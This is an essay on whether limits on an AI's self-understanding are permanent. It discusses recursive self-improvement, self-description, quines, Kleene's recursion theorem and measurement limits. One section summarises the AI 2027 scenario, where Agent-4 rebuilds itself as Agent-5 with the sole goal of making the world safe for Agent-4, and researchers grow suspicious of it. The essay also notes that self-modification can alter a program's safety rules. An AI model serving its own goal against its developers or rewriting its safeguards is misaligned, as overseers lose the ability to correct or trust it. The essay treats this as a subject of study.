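# Whether limits on self-understanding are permanent or vanish with superintelligence

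## What it means for an agent to understand itself

In the theory of artificial intelligence, self-understanding is a system's knowledge of its own workings. Many accounts of rapid AI progress assume that a capable enough system will come to understand its own mind and rebuild it at will. Others argue that a mind's knowledge of itself stays partial however capable the mind becomes, whether because of self-reference, complexity, or processes whose outcomes can be learned only by running them.

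### Basic terms

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person or a chess program. A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), describes such a machine and points out that it could design better machines, since designing machines is itself cognitive work. Later writers set different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The paper also allows that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies running side by side, which makes it harder to say who is understanding whom.

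An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems build better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement, the process that is supposed to drive it, is self-change that also improves the ability to make further improvements. Much self-change doesn't meet this definition. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gains stop. The program has improved itself without getting any better at finding improvements. Buying more memory doesn't count under his definition either, though inventing a faster type of memory would.

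The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is a little misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can improve recursively without any program rewriting its own code. The definition requires only that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

Selection slack is the room that competition leaves for traits that do not help their bearers survive or grow. Scott Alexander's essay *Studies On Slack* (2020) illustrates it with a planet of eyeless animals, where an eye needs three parts, each useless without the other two, and each part makes its bearer need 1 percent more food. Under perfectly intense competition, animals with one part always die out because they are slightly less fit than their eyeless rivals. If competition eases for a while, perhaps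 because a disaster has left a lot of empty land, they may survive long enough for their descendants to acquire the other parts. Alexander is mostly interested in traits that eventually help their bearers, as the eye does, but selection slack also covers traits that never do, such as a love of music or a scruple about lying that loses its holder business.

Self-understanding matters for selection slack because an agent with enough of it could find and remove every part of itself that uses more resources than it brings in, and competition might push it to do so. An agent that only partly understands itself might have to leave some parts alone, including its values. But good self-knowledge could also help an agent protect the values it wants to keep, so it is unclear whether better self-understanding would reduce slack or preserve it.

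### Five kinds of self-understanding

A chess program may look some moves ahead, score the resulting positions with a long table of numbers, and play the move that leads to the best score. Nobody would say it understands anything in the everyday sense, even if it can read its own file. But it can still pass or fail the kind of test that *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies to language models. The test is whether a system can form, access and use a description of itself.

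The most literal kind of self-understanding is self-description, which means holding a complete and accurate record of one's own program or structure. The chess program gets one by copying its file into memory. Genewein and colleagues call the existence of such a record, the full code, perhaps the most distinctive characteristic of artificial intelligence. No one has a comparable record of a human brain. But the program can hold all of its own code and still have no usable information about which move it will play next or why it keeps giving up its bishops.

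Self-prediction means knowing what one will do before doing it. If a chess program's log shows that it has answered a certain opening with the same knight move in all four hundred games where it faced that opening, the program can predict its next answer without examining its code. The log doesn't help in an unfamiliar position. The most reliable way for the program to predict its move is then to run its own code on the position, but by the end of that run it has already done the calculation that selects the move. Whether this counts as prediction depends on whether the aim was to know the move before playing it or before calculating it.

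A self-explanation is an account, shorter than the full record, of what an agent's parts do and why they produce its behaviour. A programmer might store a page of notes alongside the chess program, explaining that some numbers score the safety of the king, others reward open lines, and the reward for open lines is so large that the program trades away bishops to get them. The program would still have these notes if its access to the file were switched off. It could not use them to predict its move in a close position, where the choice can depend on a hundredth of a point eight moves ahead. Most of the difficulty is in making the account short enough, because one as long as the program would duplicate the record, while still including enough detail that it doesn't describe a different, simpler program.

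Self-verification means establishing that a changed version of oneself will be better or will keep a given property. A chess program could play ten thousand games against an altered copy and count the wins, or it could check a proof that the copy never makes an illegal move. The proof would cover every position, while the games would give evidence only about opponents like the one the copy faced. The program could do either without knowing why the new version plays as it does. Chess makes self-verification look easier than it is because winning is a clear measure of improvement. Yampolskiy asks how one would compare two general systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker. That comparison requires first deciding how much each skill counts.

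The last kind is self-redesign, which is changing one's own structure on purpose, with or without understanding it. The chess program could change lines of its code at random, play test games, and discard the versions that crash or lose. It would then redesign itself and verify the results without having an explanation of either. If it skipped the test games, it would redesign itself without verifying the results. A program with all the other kinds of self-understanding still could not redesign itself if someone write-protected its file.

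An agent can also redesign itself without improving, or improve without redesigning itself. Yampolskiy's lowest level of self-modification includes computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection but work no better afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from its own games. Genewein and colleagues classify it as a system that improved without changing its design, although each round of training changed its learned parameters.

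Writers on self-improvement often group these abilities together. Zhang and colleagues sort the evidence on language models into self-modelling, self-simulation, self-evaluation and self-modification, which are close to description, prediction, verification and redesign, but they have no separate category for explanation. They also use "introspection" to cover both self-simulation and self-evaluation. *Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki article by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, lists understanding one's source code and rewriting it as separate abilities of a seed AI, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It includes the code's purpose under "understanding", along with its syntax and architecture, so a program could learn the syntax and architecture by reading its own file and still not know the purpose. Grouping the abilities causes errors when an argument about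 one is taken as an argument about all of them. For example, a proof that no program can predict all of its own choices would not settle whether a program can explain the choices it has made.

### Permanent, moving and temporary limits

People who say that self-understanding has limits can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence for each.

A permanent limit applies to an agent however capable it is. A theorem can establish such a limit if its premises do not depend on the agent's capability. The standard example is the halting problem, which no single program can solve for every program and input because it requires determining whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any superintelligence, along with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list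 and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Physical laws can also establish permanent limits. For instance, the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can contain.

The halting result, however, rules out only a single method that works on every program. It does not prevent a chess program with a two-minute clock from proving that it always stops. Genewein and colleagues similarly concede that the limits on their list, though real, do not easily show whether a given concrete ability is possible.

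A moving limit recedes as an agent becomes more capable, but there is always some part of its current self that the agent cannot explain. Evidence for such a limit has to compare the growth rate of *S*, the number of parts of the agent that need explaining, with that of *U*, the number the agent can explain. Both rise with capability. The limit is a moving one if *U* keeps rising without end but always stays below *S*.

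In a hypothetical example, an agent has 1,000 parts and can explain 400 of them. Some generations later, it has 10,000 parts and can explain 2,000. It could now explain all of its former self, but the number of its own parts it can't explain has grown from 600 to 8,000. No single part has to stay mysterious forever, since a later version may explain it, but the agent never has a complete account of itself as it is now.

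Yampolskiy describes a severe version of this limit, which he calls the Munchausen obstacle after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The intelligence a system needs to understand itself might grow exponentially with its complexity, so a system that could at first analyse itself completely might lose that ability by improving. He offers this as a possibility and doesn't measure how fast the required intelligence or the system's ability to understand grows. If that ability grew faster than the requirement and overtook it, the limit would be temporary.

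A limit is temporary if enough capability, time or resources would remove it. If the chess program cannot copy its file because the file is bigger than the free memory, more memory solves the problem. Many obstacles are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem", the lack of any scalable way to measure general intelligence above the human level, and say that it is hard to know whether bottlenecks like this one will stop progress for years or merely slow it. This problem affects self-verification, because a system without such a measure cannot show that its successor is better. A lack of resources can also be a permanent limit, as when a computation needs more matter or energy than the universe can supply.

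An agent's limits on predicting itself could be permanent while its limits on explaining itself are temporary, or the reverse. Whether the limits are permanent is therefore a separate question for each of the five kinds of self-understanding.

### Which self, and whose understanding

Suppose the chess program has reached its third version and keeps version 2 in storage. It can run version 2, halt it halfway through a move and take it apart, and version 2 doesn't change as a result of what the program learns. Version 3 is harder to study because whatever the program learns about its present self goes into its memory, which changes what it was describing. Writing the results elsewhere does not obviously help because, as Yampolskiy points out, any external memory the system writes to becomes part of the system and needs modelling too.

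Version 4 exists only as a plan. The program wrote that plan and may know it completely, yet still be unable to predict how version 4 will play. If it could work out each of version 4's moves in time to use them, it could play those moves itself and would not need the upgrade. Version 4 may also not be the same agent. Yampolskiy notes that recursive self-improvement may replace most of the source code from one generation to the next, and he suggests thinking of the system as building a different one that is better at achieving the same goals. So an agent might understand its past self thoroughly, its present self only partly, and its successor mostly through the plan for it. An intelligence explosion depends most on the step from the present self to the successor.

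A digital system can make perfect copies of itself, memory included, and pause one while another examines it. The two are identical at the moment of copying, but as soon as the examiner learns anything, it is studying an earlier version of itself.

Copies can also divide the work. In a group of a thousand, some could study how the program searches, others its table of scores, and others how it uses its time on the clock. Between them they might explain every part, even if no single copy could explain the whole. It is then fair to say that the collective understands itself, as long as the copies combine their explanations when a decision depends on them, but no individual copy does. The collective is also a bigger thing to understand than any one copy, because it includes the messages and the division of labour between them. In the mixed research arrangements that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*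 describes, the people involved may hold some of the explanation.

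## The argument that a superintelligence will understand and rebuild itself

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require any machine to understand itself, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines without knowing how its own mind works. Good also discusses a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. It could do that without being able to explain how its old equipment works.

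Good doesn't expect the builders to understand the machine fully either. He thinks they will need to know more about the human brain or human thought. But he expects the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learns what words mean through reinforcement, much as a child does, so the builders can leave many problems of semantics unsolved. If people can build a mind without understanding everything it learns, that mind might be able to build its successor the same way.

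In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out Good's reasoning step by step. Suppose a system is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If it can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and that system can do the same, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives several ways this could fail. More intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to 5 percent in the next and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off only about 21 percent above its starting point.

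None of this requires self-understanding. Chalmers thinks that machine learning or artificial evolution could produce human-level AI, and a designer can improve a learning algorithm without understanding the systems it produces. Critics have mostly disputed the assumed growth rates. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible growth assumptions. Whether he is right does not depend on whether machines can explain themselves.

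In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. A chess program with access to its source code, for example, would have a reason to study computer science, because more efficient algorithms would help it win more games. This argument explains why a system would want an accurate model of itself but doesn't show that the system can get one.

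In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) makes self-understanding part of the definition of a seed AI, along with self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He expects this understanding to develop in four stages. In the first, the AI can only make code run faster without changing what it computes, as an ordinary compiler does. In the second, it knows what simple pieces of code are for, so it can recognise two different ways of storing a list as solutions to the same problem. In the third, it can connect an algorithm to a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, so it can invent and test alternatives. In the fourth, it can connect its general idea of what intelligence is to its view of its own thinking, and that view to its source code and stored data.

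Yudkowsky uses separate scales for how much the AI understands and how much it improves. Even an AI in the last stage might invent new mental processes that are no better than the ones it has.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a more limited claim about self-understanding. Bostrom expects a seed AI to improve at first through trial and error, new information and help from its programmers, and later to understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms, which doesn't imply complete understanding. He models the speed of an intelligence explosion as the skilled effort put into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Self-understanding isn't a separate term in this formula, although it would presumably make the effort more skilled.

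### Agent-4 and Agent-5

The clearest recent statement of the claim comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. *AI 2027* presents this as one of many possible futures and says that its forecasts for after 2026 are much less well grounded than those for earlier years.

The earlier systems in the story can't explain themselves. OpenBrain's safety team finds some of the circuits that one of them, Agent-3, uses to store and retrieve knowledge, but is far from understanding all of Agent-3's trillions of parameters. Agent-3 also fails to understand its successor, Agent-4, by working up from individual circuits.

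Agent-4 at first knows about as little as humans do about how AI goals work, but 300,000 copies of it are running at 60 times human speed. In November 2027 it comes to understand its own cognition. Training has left it with a jumble of circuits and millions of conflicting rules of thumb, which it untangles much as a software engineer might reduce a messy program to a few clear lines. The result, Agent-5, is something between a neural network and an ordinary program, with many of its weights rewritten as code that is readable, though "very long and arcane". It is smarter, faster and more rational than Agent-4.

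An appendix suggests how Agent-4 might get there:

1. It runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny neural networks and develops theories to explain their odd behaviour, such as networks that suddenly start to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples.
2. It uses these theories to find understandable and more efficient algorithms that can do what small networks do, such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
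3. It works out which of its techniques still succeed on larger networks, and refines them until they scale efficiently.
4. It uses them to identify the important circuits in itself.

The beginning of this plan is realistic, since researchers have already reverse-engineered small networks that do addition. The doubtful step is the third, in which Agent-4 refines its techniques until they scale. This assumes that techniques that scale exist and that Agent-4 can find them, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

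Agent-4 has a self-description from the start, because its weights are in a file. In November it gains a self-explanation, which it uses to redesign itself. Even in this optimistic story, the explanation has gaps. Agent-4 understands its circuits well enough to rewrite many of its weights, but not all of them. It also doesn't know exactly what it wants, and has to decide which of its preferences are real goals and which are urges it doesn't endorse. It leaves most of this question for later and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

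### The argument in five premises

The full argument, that a capable enough agent will understand its own mind and rebuild it at will, needs at least five premises:

1. The agent can read its whole structure.
2. It can pause, copy and experiment on itself.
3. Understanding is a skill that grows with intelligence, and it applies to the agent's own mind as well as to other things.
4. A tangled mind has a simpler equivalent.
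5. An agent that understands itself can rewrite itself.

Digital minds have several advantages over brains in reading and experimenting on themselves. People can observe almost nothing of how their own brains work. As Yudkowsky points out, you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus encoding the memory. A computer can log every step a program takes, save the program's exact state and restore it later. Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI could have a sense for code, as people have a sense of sight, whereas human programmers must rely on abstract reasoning. An AI would also not get bored by repetitive work. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of steps in sequence, so an AI might do simple kinds of deliberate thinking far faster than a person. Bostrom adds that software is easy to edit and copy. An agent could make a thousand copies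 of itself, disable a different part in each, and compare the results, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

These advantages have limits, but mostly temporary ones. An agent can't read its own weights if its developer keeps them on a server it can't access. Experiments also need computing power. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main limit on what Agent-4's copies can achieve. This is one reason Agent-4 chooses to study the insides of neural networks, a field that Kokotajlo and colleagues think needs relatively more thought and less computing power.

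A bigger problem for the argument is that outsiders can have the same advantages. When OpenBrain becomes suspicious in the scenario's alternative ending, its researchers isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. The company that trains a model has all of its weights and can run any experiment it can afford. Yet OpenBrain can't explain Agent-3, so complete access and unlimited copying are not enough for understanding. The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which claim that understanding grows with intelligence and that a tangled mind has a simpler equivalent.

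The best argument that a superintelligence will understand itself is that a mind is just another complicated system. Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI will have trouble understanding itself for the same reason it will have trouble understanding anything complicated. At first it will understand only small parts with clear purposes, probably with programmers explaining those purposes. As it gets better at understanding complicated systems in general, it should get better at understanding itself. *AI 2027* similarly assumes that AI systems have no more inborn knowledge of their own cognition than people have of neuroscience, so Agent-4, which is very good at research, has to learn about itself that way.

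Chalmers points out that an explosion in one ability spreads to another only if the two rise together. Programming ability might drive an explosion, because better programmers can write programs that are even better programmers. He thinks scientific ability is more likely to rise with it than the ability to be happy. Self-explanation seems closer to science than to happiness, so it may rise too. But an agent might also become a better programmer by inventing better learning algorithms, which would produce ever more capable systems that neither it nor anyone else could explain. Whether self-explanation keeps up with capability therefore depends on how the agent improves.

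The history of human science gives this argument only limited support. Yudkowsky notes that human knowledge has grown enormously while the human brain has stayed essentially the same. Neuroscientists have therefore had a fixed target, whereas an agent that keeps improving itself may grow in complexity faster than in understanding. It could avoid this problem by studying a fixed version of itself, as Agent-4 does before it builds Agent-5. Even then, at some level of capability, an agent has to be able to explain a whole agent of that same level. If an agent has *S* parts and can explain *U* parts, the premise is that *U* rises with intelligence, but the conclusion requires *U* to reach *S*.

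The claim about simpler equivalents matters because *U* could reach *S* more easily if the agent could make *S* smaller. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two arguments for the claim. The first is that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, improves performance through small changes. It can get stuck at a design that no small change improves much, even though a large change would. Evolution has the same weakness, and they give the human eye as an example of a design that could be better. An agent that understood the design could make the large change directly. The second argument is that language models tend to learn complicated rules of thumb where a general method would do better. The models are much worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator, so an agent that understood its own arithmetic circuits could replace them with a calculator. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that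 more complicated mental operations probably have more general forms too.

Arithmetic is a favourable example because people already know a short, exact method for it. Much of what a mind contains is different. An agent that knows the past tenses of English irregular verbs has to store them, because no elegant rule will produce "went" from "go". Thousands of abilities may be partly like addition and partly like irregular verbs. How far a mind can shrink depends on the proportions, which nobody has measured for a system like Agent-4.

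Yudkowsky, who put self-understanding into the definition of a seed AI, doubts that minds are simple underneath. He describes intelligence as the complex expression of "a complex set of principles", and blames many of AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single simple process will explain everything. He thinks designers can clean up some of evolution's work, but wants them to do it anxiously, because a part that looks like clutter may be important. For example, there is some evidence from people with brain damage that the brain area that recognises faces also supports the ability to become an expert at telling other kinds of things apart by sight, so leaving it out of an AI that doesn't need to recognise faces could weaken that ability too.

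Omohundro (2007) offers a different kind of support, arguing in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture, derived from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. In his later paper, self-improving systems come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much the system values it. If he is right, the part of a mind that makes choices may have a simple form. But the mind's knowledge could still be very tangled, so an agent might know exactly how much it values each outcome without knowing how it predicts which one will happen.

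The number of possible rewrites also depends on what "equivalent" means. Agent-5 is not strictly equivalent to Agent-4, since it is more intelligent and has a different goal. If the simpler version only has to be better at some tasks, the agent has many rewrites to choose from. There may be far fewer if it also has to keep every value and habit the agent cares about, and the agent has to know what those are before it can check for them.

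The premise that rewriting follows from understanding is easier to defend. A designer with a plan can make many changes at once, including changes that would be harmful on their own. Yudkowsky gives the example of the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" of DNA to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning would allow new kinds of protein, but it would break the existing genes that use that word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Evolution can't coordinate those changes, but a designer who knew where the word occurred could replace every instance before giving it a new meaning.

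As in the chess example, though, understanding is neither sufficient for redesign nor clearly necessary. Even an agent with full access to its own code needs enough computing power to build a new version and a way to check it. Agent-4 has to solve its own alignment problem by making sure that Agent-5 will serve it.

### The thesis that powerful agents will be highly optimized

*Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, a wiki article by Yudkowsky and Bagiński on the forum LessWrong, defends the related thesis that any agent with enough cognitive power to affect whether humanity survives will probably have been through strong, general optimization. This optimization can come from training, human designers, or the agent itself. The thesis doesn't mention self-understanding.

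They give two arguments, either of which would be enough. The first is that the practical ways of producing a very capable agent involve a lot of optimization, so an agent powerful enough to matter will already have been heavily optimized. The second is that a powerful agent would go on to optimize itself.

A system can be powerful without being highly optimized. A chess program with badly written code could beat every human player if it ran on a large enough computer. Similarly, in the article's counterexample, developers run algorithms they already know with a great deal of computing power, and somehow prevent the resulting agent from modifying itself or creating other agents. This scenario has to defeat both arguments. Yudkowsky and Bagiński think the second would be harder to defeat, because the developers would need stronger controls on what the agent can do, or an agent more willing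 to accept correction.

Only the argument from self-optimization is relevant to self-understanding, and it is less relevant than one might expect. An agent that could explain a fifth of its parts could redesign that fifth deliberately and leave the rest to further training. The whole agent might end up highly optimized even if it still didn't understand most of itself. The thesis could therefore be true even if the argument for complete self-understanding fails.

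The thesis is also uncertain, and Yudkowsky once gave it a probability of 75 percent. Readers have questioned whether most agents powerful enough to matter would be optimized. An AI whose developers deliberately limited its abilities might be powerful enough to matter without having gone through this kind of optimization.

Readers have also asked what "strong" and "general" mean. "Strong" might mean that selection pushed in the same direction for many generations. "General" might mean that selection acted on many of the agent's features, or that it pushed the agent towards being a better general optimizer. These two meanings of "general" leave different amounts of selection slack. An agent intensely selected to be a better general optimizer might still love music, if the music used few resources and nothing selected against it. Pressure on every feature, including how the agent spends its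 spare time, would be much more likely to remove that love of music.

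## Whether an agent can contain a complete description of itself

The argument that a superintelligence will rebuild itself starts from the premise that the system can read its whole structure. According to an old objection, no agent can hold a complete description of itself, because the description would be part of the agent. It would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on without end. In the same way, a perfectly detailed map of a town, laid out in the town square, would have to show itself.

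### The regress objection

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, turn this objection into a theorem about "limited self-awareness". In their sense, an agent is aware of something if it observes it and has a model that predicts it. The theorem is that every agent contains internal processes it isn't aware of, given six assumptions:

1. Agents have limited computing resources.
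2. Every process uses some of those resources.
3. There is a minimum cost that no process can go below.
4. Information takes time to travel.
5. Awareness of a process can lag behind the process only by a limited time.
6. A diagram with an arrow from each aware process to the process it is aware of can represent all of the agent's awareness.

Brcic and Yampolskiy begin their proof, which they label a sketch, by arguing that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which would take infinite resources. The rest of the proof has two cases. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. If every process has an arrow pointing to it, they treat a whole connected group of processes as one larger process, which can't be aware of itself.

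The second case proves less than it seems to. If two processes could monitor each other, the agent would be aware of both, and the theorem would imply only that it is unaware of the pair as a single process. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops are possible. The chain is also endless only if each level of awareness needs a separate model with its own resources. That may be true of a live model that must keep up with a running process, but a single written text can serve for every level.

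### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. This one is in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.

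The second line puts the template into its own gap and prints the result. The output starts with `s = ` and the template in quotation marks, as a programmer would type it, which reproduces the program's first line. A line break and `print(s % s)` follow, with the template's double percent sign now a single one, so the output is identical to the program.

There is no regress because the template has a gap where a copy of itself would go. The second line uses the template twice, as the pattern and as the text that fills the gap. The text between the quotation marks is 21 characters long, while the whole program is 40, counting the line break. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a finite text can't contain an exact copy of itself as a smaller part. But it can contain a shorter text from which it can build the whole.

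*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) divides the work of self-description between two machines, Alice and Bob. Alice prints a description of Bob. Bob takes any text and computes the description of a machine that prints it, so when given Alice's output, it produces a description of Alice. Together they can describe the whole system, although Bob contains no description of Alice.

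Printing is the simplest thing a program can do with its own text. Changing the second line, and the template to match, would let the program count its own letters or search itself for errors.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this method works for any task a computer can do. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that he had essentially constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone built a computer.

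In words, the theorem is that you may write a program as if it already had its own full text, and some actual program will do what you wrote. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains it in much the same way. In symbols, which *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) also uses, for every computable function *f* with two inputs there is a program *e* such that, for every *y*,

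φₑ(*y*) ≃ *f*(*e*, *y*)

Here φₑ is the function that program *e* computes, and ≃ means that both sides give the same result or both run forever. The first input of *f* is a program's text and the second is ordinary data. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is *x*, then *e* is a quine. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the number of times the letter *y* occurs in *x*, then *e* counts how often a letter occurs in its own text.

To prove this, let *d*(*x*) be the program you get from any two-input program *x* by fixing its first input to the text of *x*. Running *d*(*x*) on *y* then gives the same result as running *x* on *x* and *y*. Now let *v* be a program that takes *x* and *y* and computes *f*(*d*(*x*), *y*), and let *e* be *d*(*v*). Running *e* on *y* is the same as running *v* on *v* and *y*, which gives *f*(*d*(*v*), *y*). Since *d*(*v*) is *e*, this is *f*(*e*, *y*).

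In this proof, *v* corresponds to the quine's template, and *d* fills the gap. The proof works however complicated *f* is, so *f* could be everything a superintelligence does, with the superintelligence's own text as one of the inputs.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann found a similar design for machines that build copies of themselves. In lectures published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he imagined a machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, which it picks up and assembles.

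The machine consists of a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit, and a tape that describes all three. The building unit follows the instructions on the tape to assemble a new set of units. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The control unit coordinates the work and attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way.

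The machine both follows the instructions on the tape and copies the tape, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the feature that avoids an infinite regress.

Von Neumann worked out a detailed version on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of a small number of states. The machine and its tape needed about 200,000 squares. This was far too many for the computers of the time, but the limit was temporary, and the first implementation, with some simplifications, appeared in 1995.

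Zhang and colleagues note that any new ability has to be added to both the machine and its description, so the total grows about twice as fast as it otherwise would. But if an agent becomes a thousand times bigger, its description still takes up about the same share of it, so growth alone doesn't make a complete self-description impossible.

### Text and momentary state

A quine describes a text that stays the same while the program runs. A running agent also has a state that changes, which includes everything in its memory at a given instant, such as half-finished calculations. A memory of *N* bits can't hold both an uncompressed record of all *N* bits and anything else, such as the program that uses the record.

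Compression can shorten the descriptions of only some states. A memory of *N* bits has 2ᴺ possible states, but there are only 2ᴺ − 1 strings of fewer than *N* bits, so at least one state has no shorter description. Fewer than one state in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The states an agent is actually in may be unusually orderly, so it might sometimes be able to hold a complete compressed record of itself, but it couldn't do this for every state its memory can be in.

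Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system changes at random.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by the observer having fewer independent ways to vary than the whole system. Suppose a room has three switches and an observer's entire memory consists of two of them. The room has eight possible states and the memory only four, so some states of the room must share the same memory state. The observer can't tell those states apart, whatever it measures.

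An agent keeps its records in one part of itself, so Breuer's result applies to what the agent can learn about its whole state from those records. But the result guarantees only that at least one pair of states will look the same to the agent, and those two states might differ in a single unimportant bit. The result also concerns only present states, so an agent could still study a saved copy of an earlier one.

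In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) uses Kleene's theorem to show that a deterministic system capable of running any program can contain a complete theory of itself (self-representation). But he argues that finding out one's own state by measuring it (self-inspection) is limited, because measuring something changes it.

His proof is a diagonal argument, which builds a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal method gives. If you had a list of every possible measurement, you could apply each one to itself, then define a new measurement whose result for each item differs from the result that item gives for itself. The new measurement can't be on the list, because its result for itself would have to differ from itself. In Svozil's version, the disturbance caused by measuring makes the results differ.

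The proof therefore depends on how large that disturbance has to be. Svozil accepts that in classical physics it could be as small as you like, for example if a very light instrument measured a very heavy object. In quantum mechanics, an interaction exchanges at least one quantum, so there is a minimum disturbance. This limit is permanent, but it barely hinders reading a program. A computer can read a bit without changing its value, even though it can't find out the exact physical state of the chip that stores it.

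Complete access to its own state would not free an agent from every physical limit on what it can learn either. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study a simplified world of classical particles, where an observer learns about another system by interacting with it. Even if the observer's records include its own entire state, it can learn at most half of the other system's variables when it starts with only partial information about its measuring equipment. This limit comes from the interactions the model allows, not from self-reference. It could in principle affect an agent that studies a physical copy of itself, but digital memory avoids most of the difficulty because a computer can copy stored bits into blank memory.

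### Whether self-improvement requires a self-description

Zhang and colleagues argue that sustained self-improvement requires a self-description. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and produces a modified version of itself.

A theorem shows that a self-modifying program can turn itself into any other program through a series of changes, with every version along the way still able to modify itself. Any part of the program can change, including any safety rules in its code. But in the proof, the program goes through possible texts in order and accepts every one, so the theorem doesn't show that it can recognise a better design.

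They also prove a result in the other direction. A finite program that can deliberately make any edit to itself must contain a description of its whole text and the machinery to generate the text from that description. If it can make any edit, it can make one that changes nothing, and its output is then its complete text. The proof assumes that the program computes the changes itself and that nothing outside it supplies its text.

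Both assumptions exclude important cases. The first excludes ordinary software that can read its own code from a file instead of generating it. Zhang and colleagues regard such a system as dependent on outside help, but a quine also depends on the software that runs Python. The second excludes random mutation, yet Zhang and colleagues describe how random changes to the tape could lead von Neumann's machines to evolve into more sophisticated ones.

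Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold". Below it, they suggest, errors accumulate and progress stalls, while at or above it each round can bring real gains. They find no evidence that present language models have crossed it.

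Zhang and colleagues think that to cross this threshold, a system needs a functional self-description as well as a copy of its text. By this they mean a model of how it processes inputs, makes mistakes and would respond to changes. Their proofs don't establish this. The theorem about deliberate edits requires only that a program can generate its text, and the two-line quine can do that without any information about its own faults. Better evidence would come from comparing systems that have good functional self-descriptions with similar systems that lack them, to see whose improvements last longer.

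### Which limits are permanent

No permanent limit prevents a program from holding its own text, since a lack of access or memory is only temporary. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model's weights are orders of magnitude larger than the amount of text it can take in at once. But a model with access to its weights could store them in a file and examine them a piece at a time.

An agent that can't get the text of its own program could try to infer the program from its behaviour, but Svozil points out that no general method can find the rule behind every pattern of behaviour. That limit on inference is permanent, though it stops mattering to the agent once someone gives it the text.

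An agent also can never record its entire present state, because any memory it adds to hold the record becomes part of that state.

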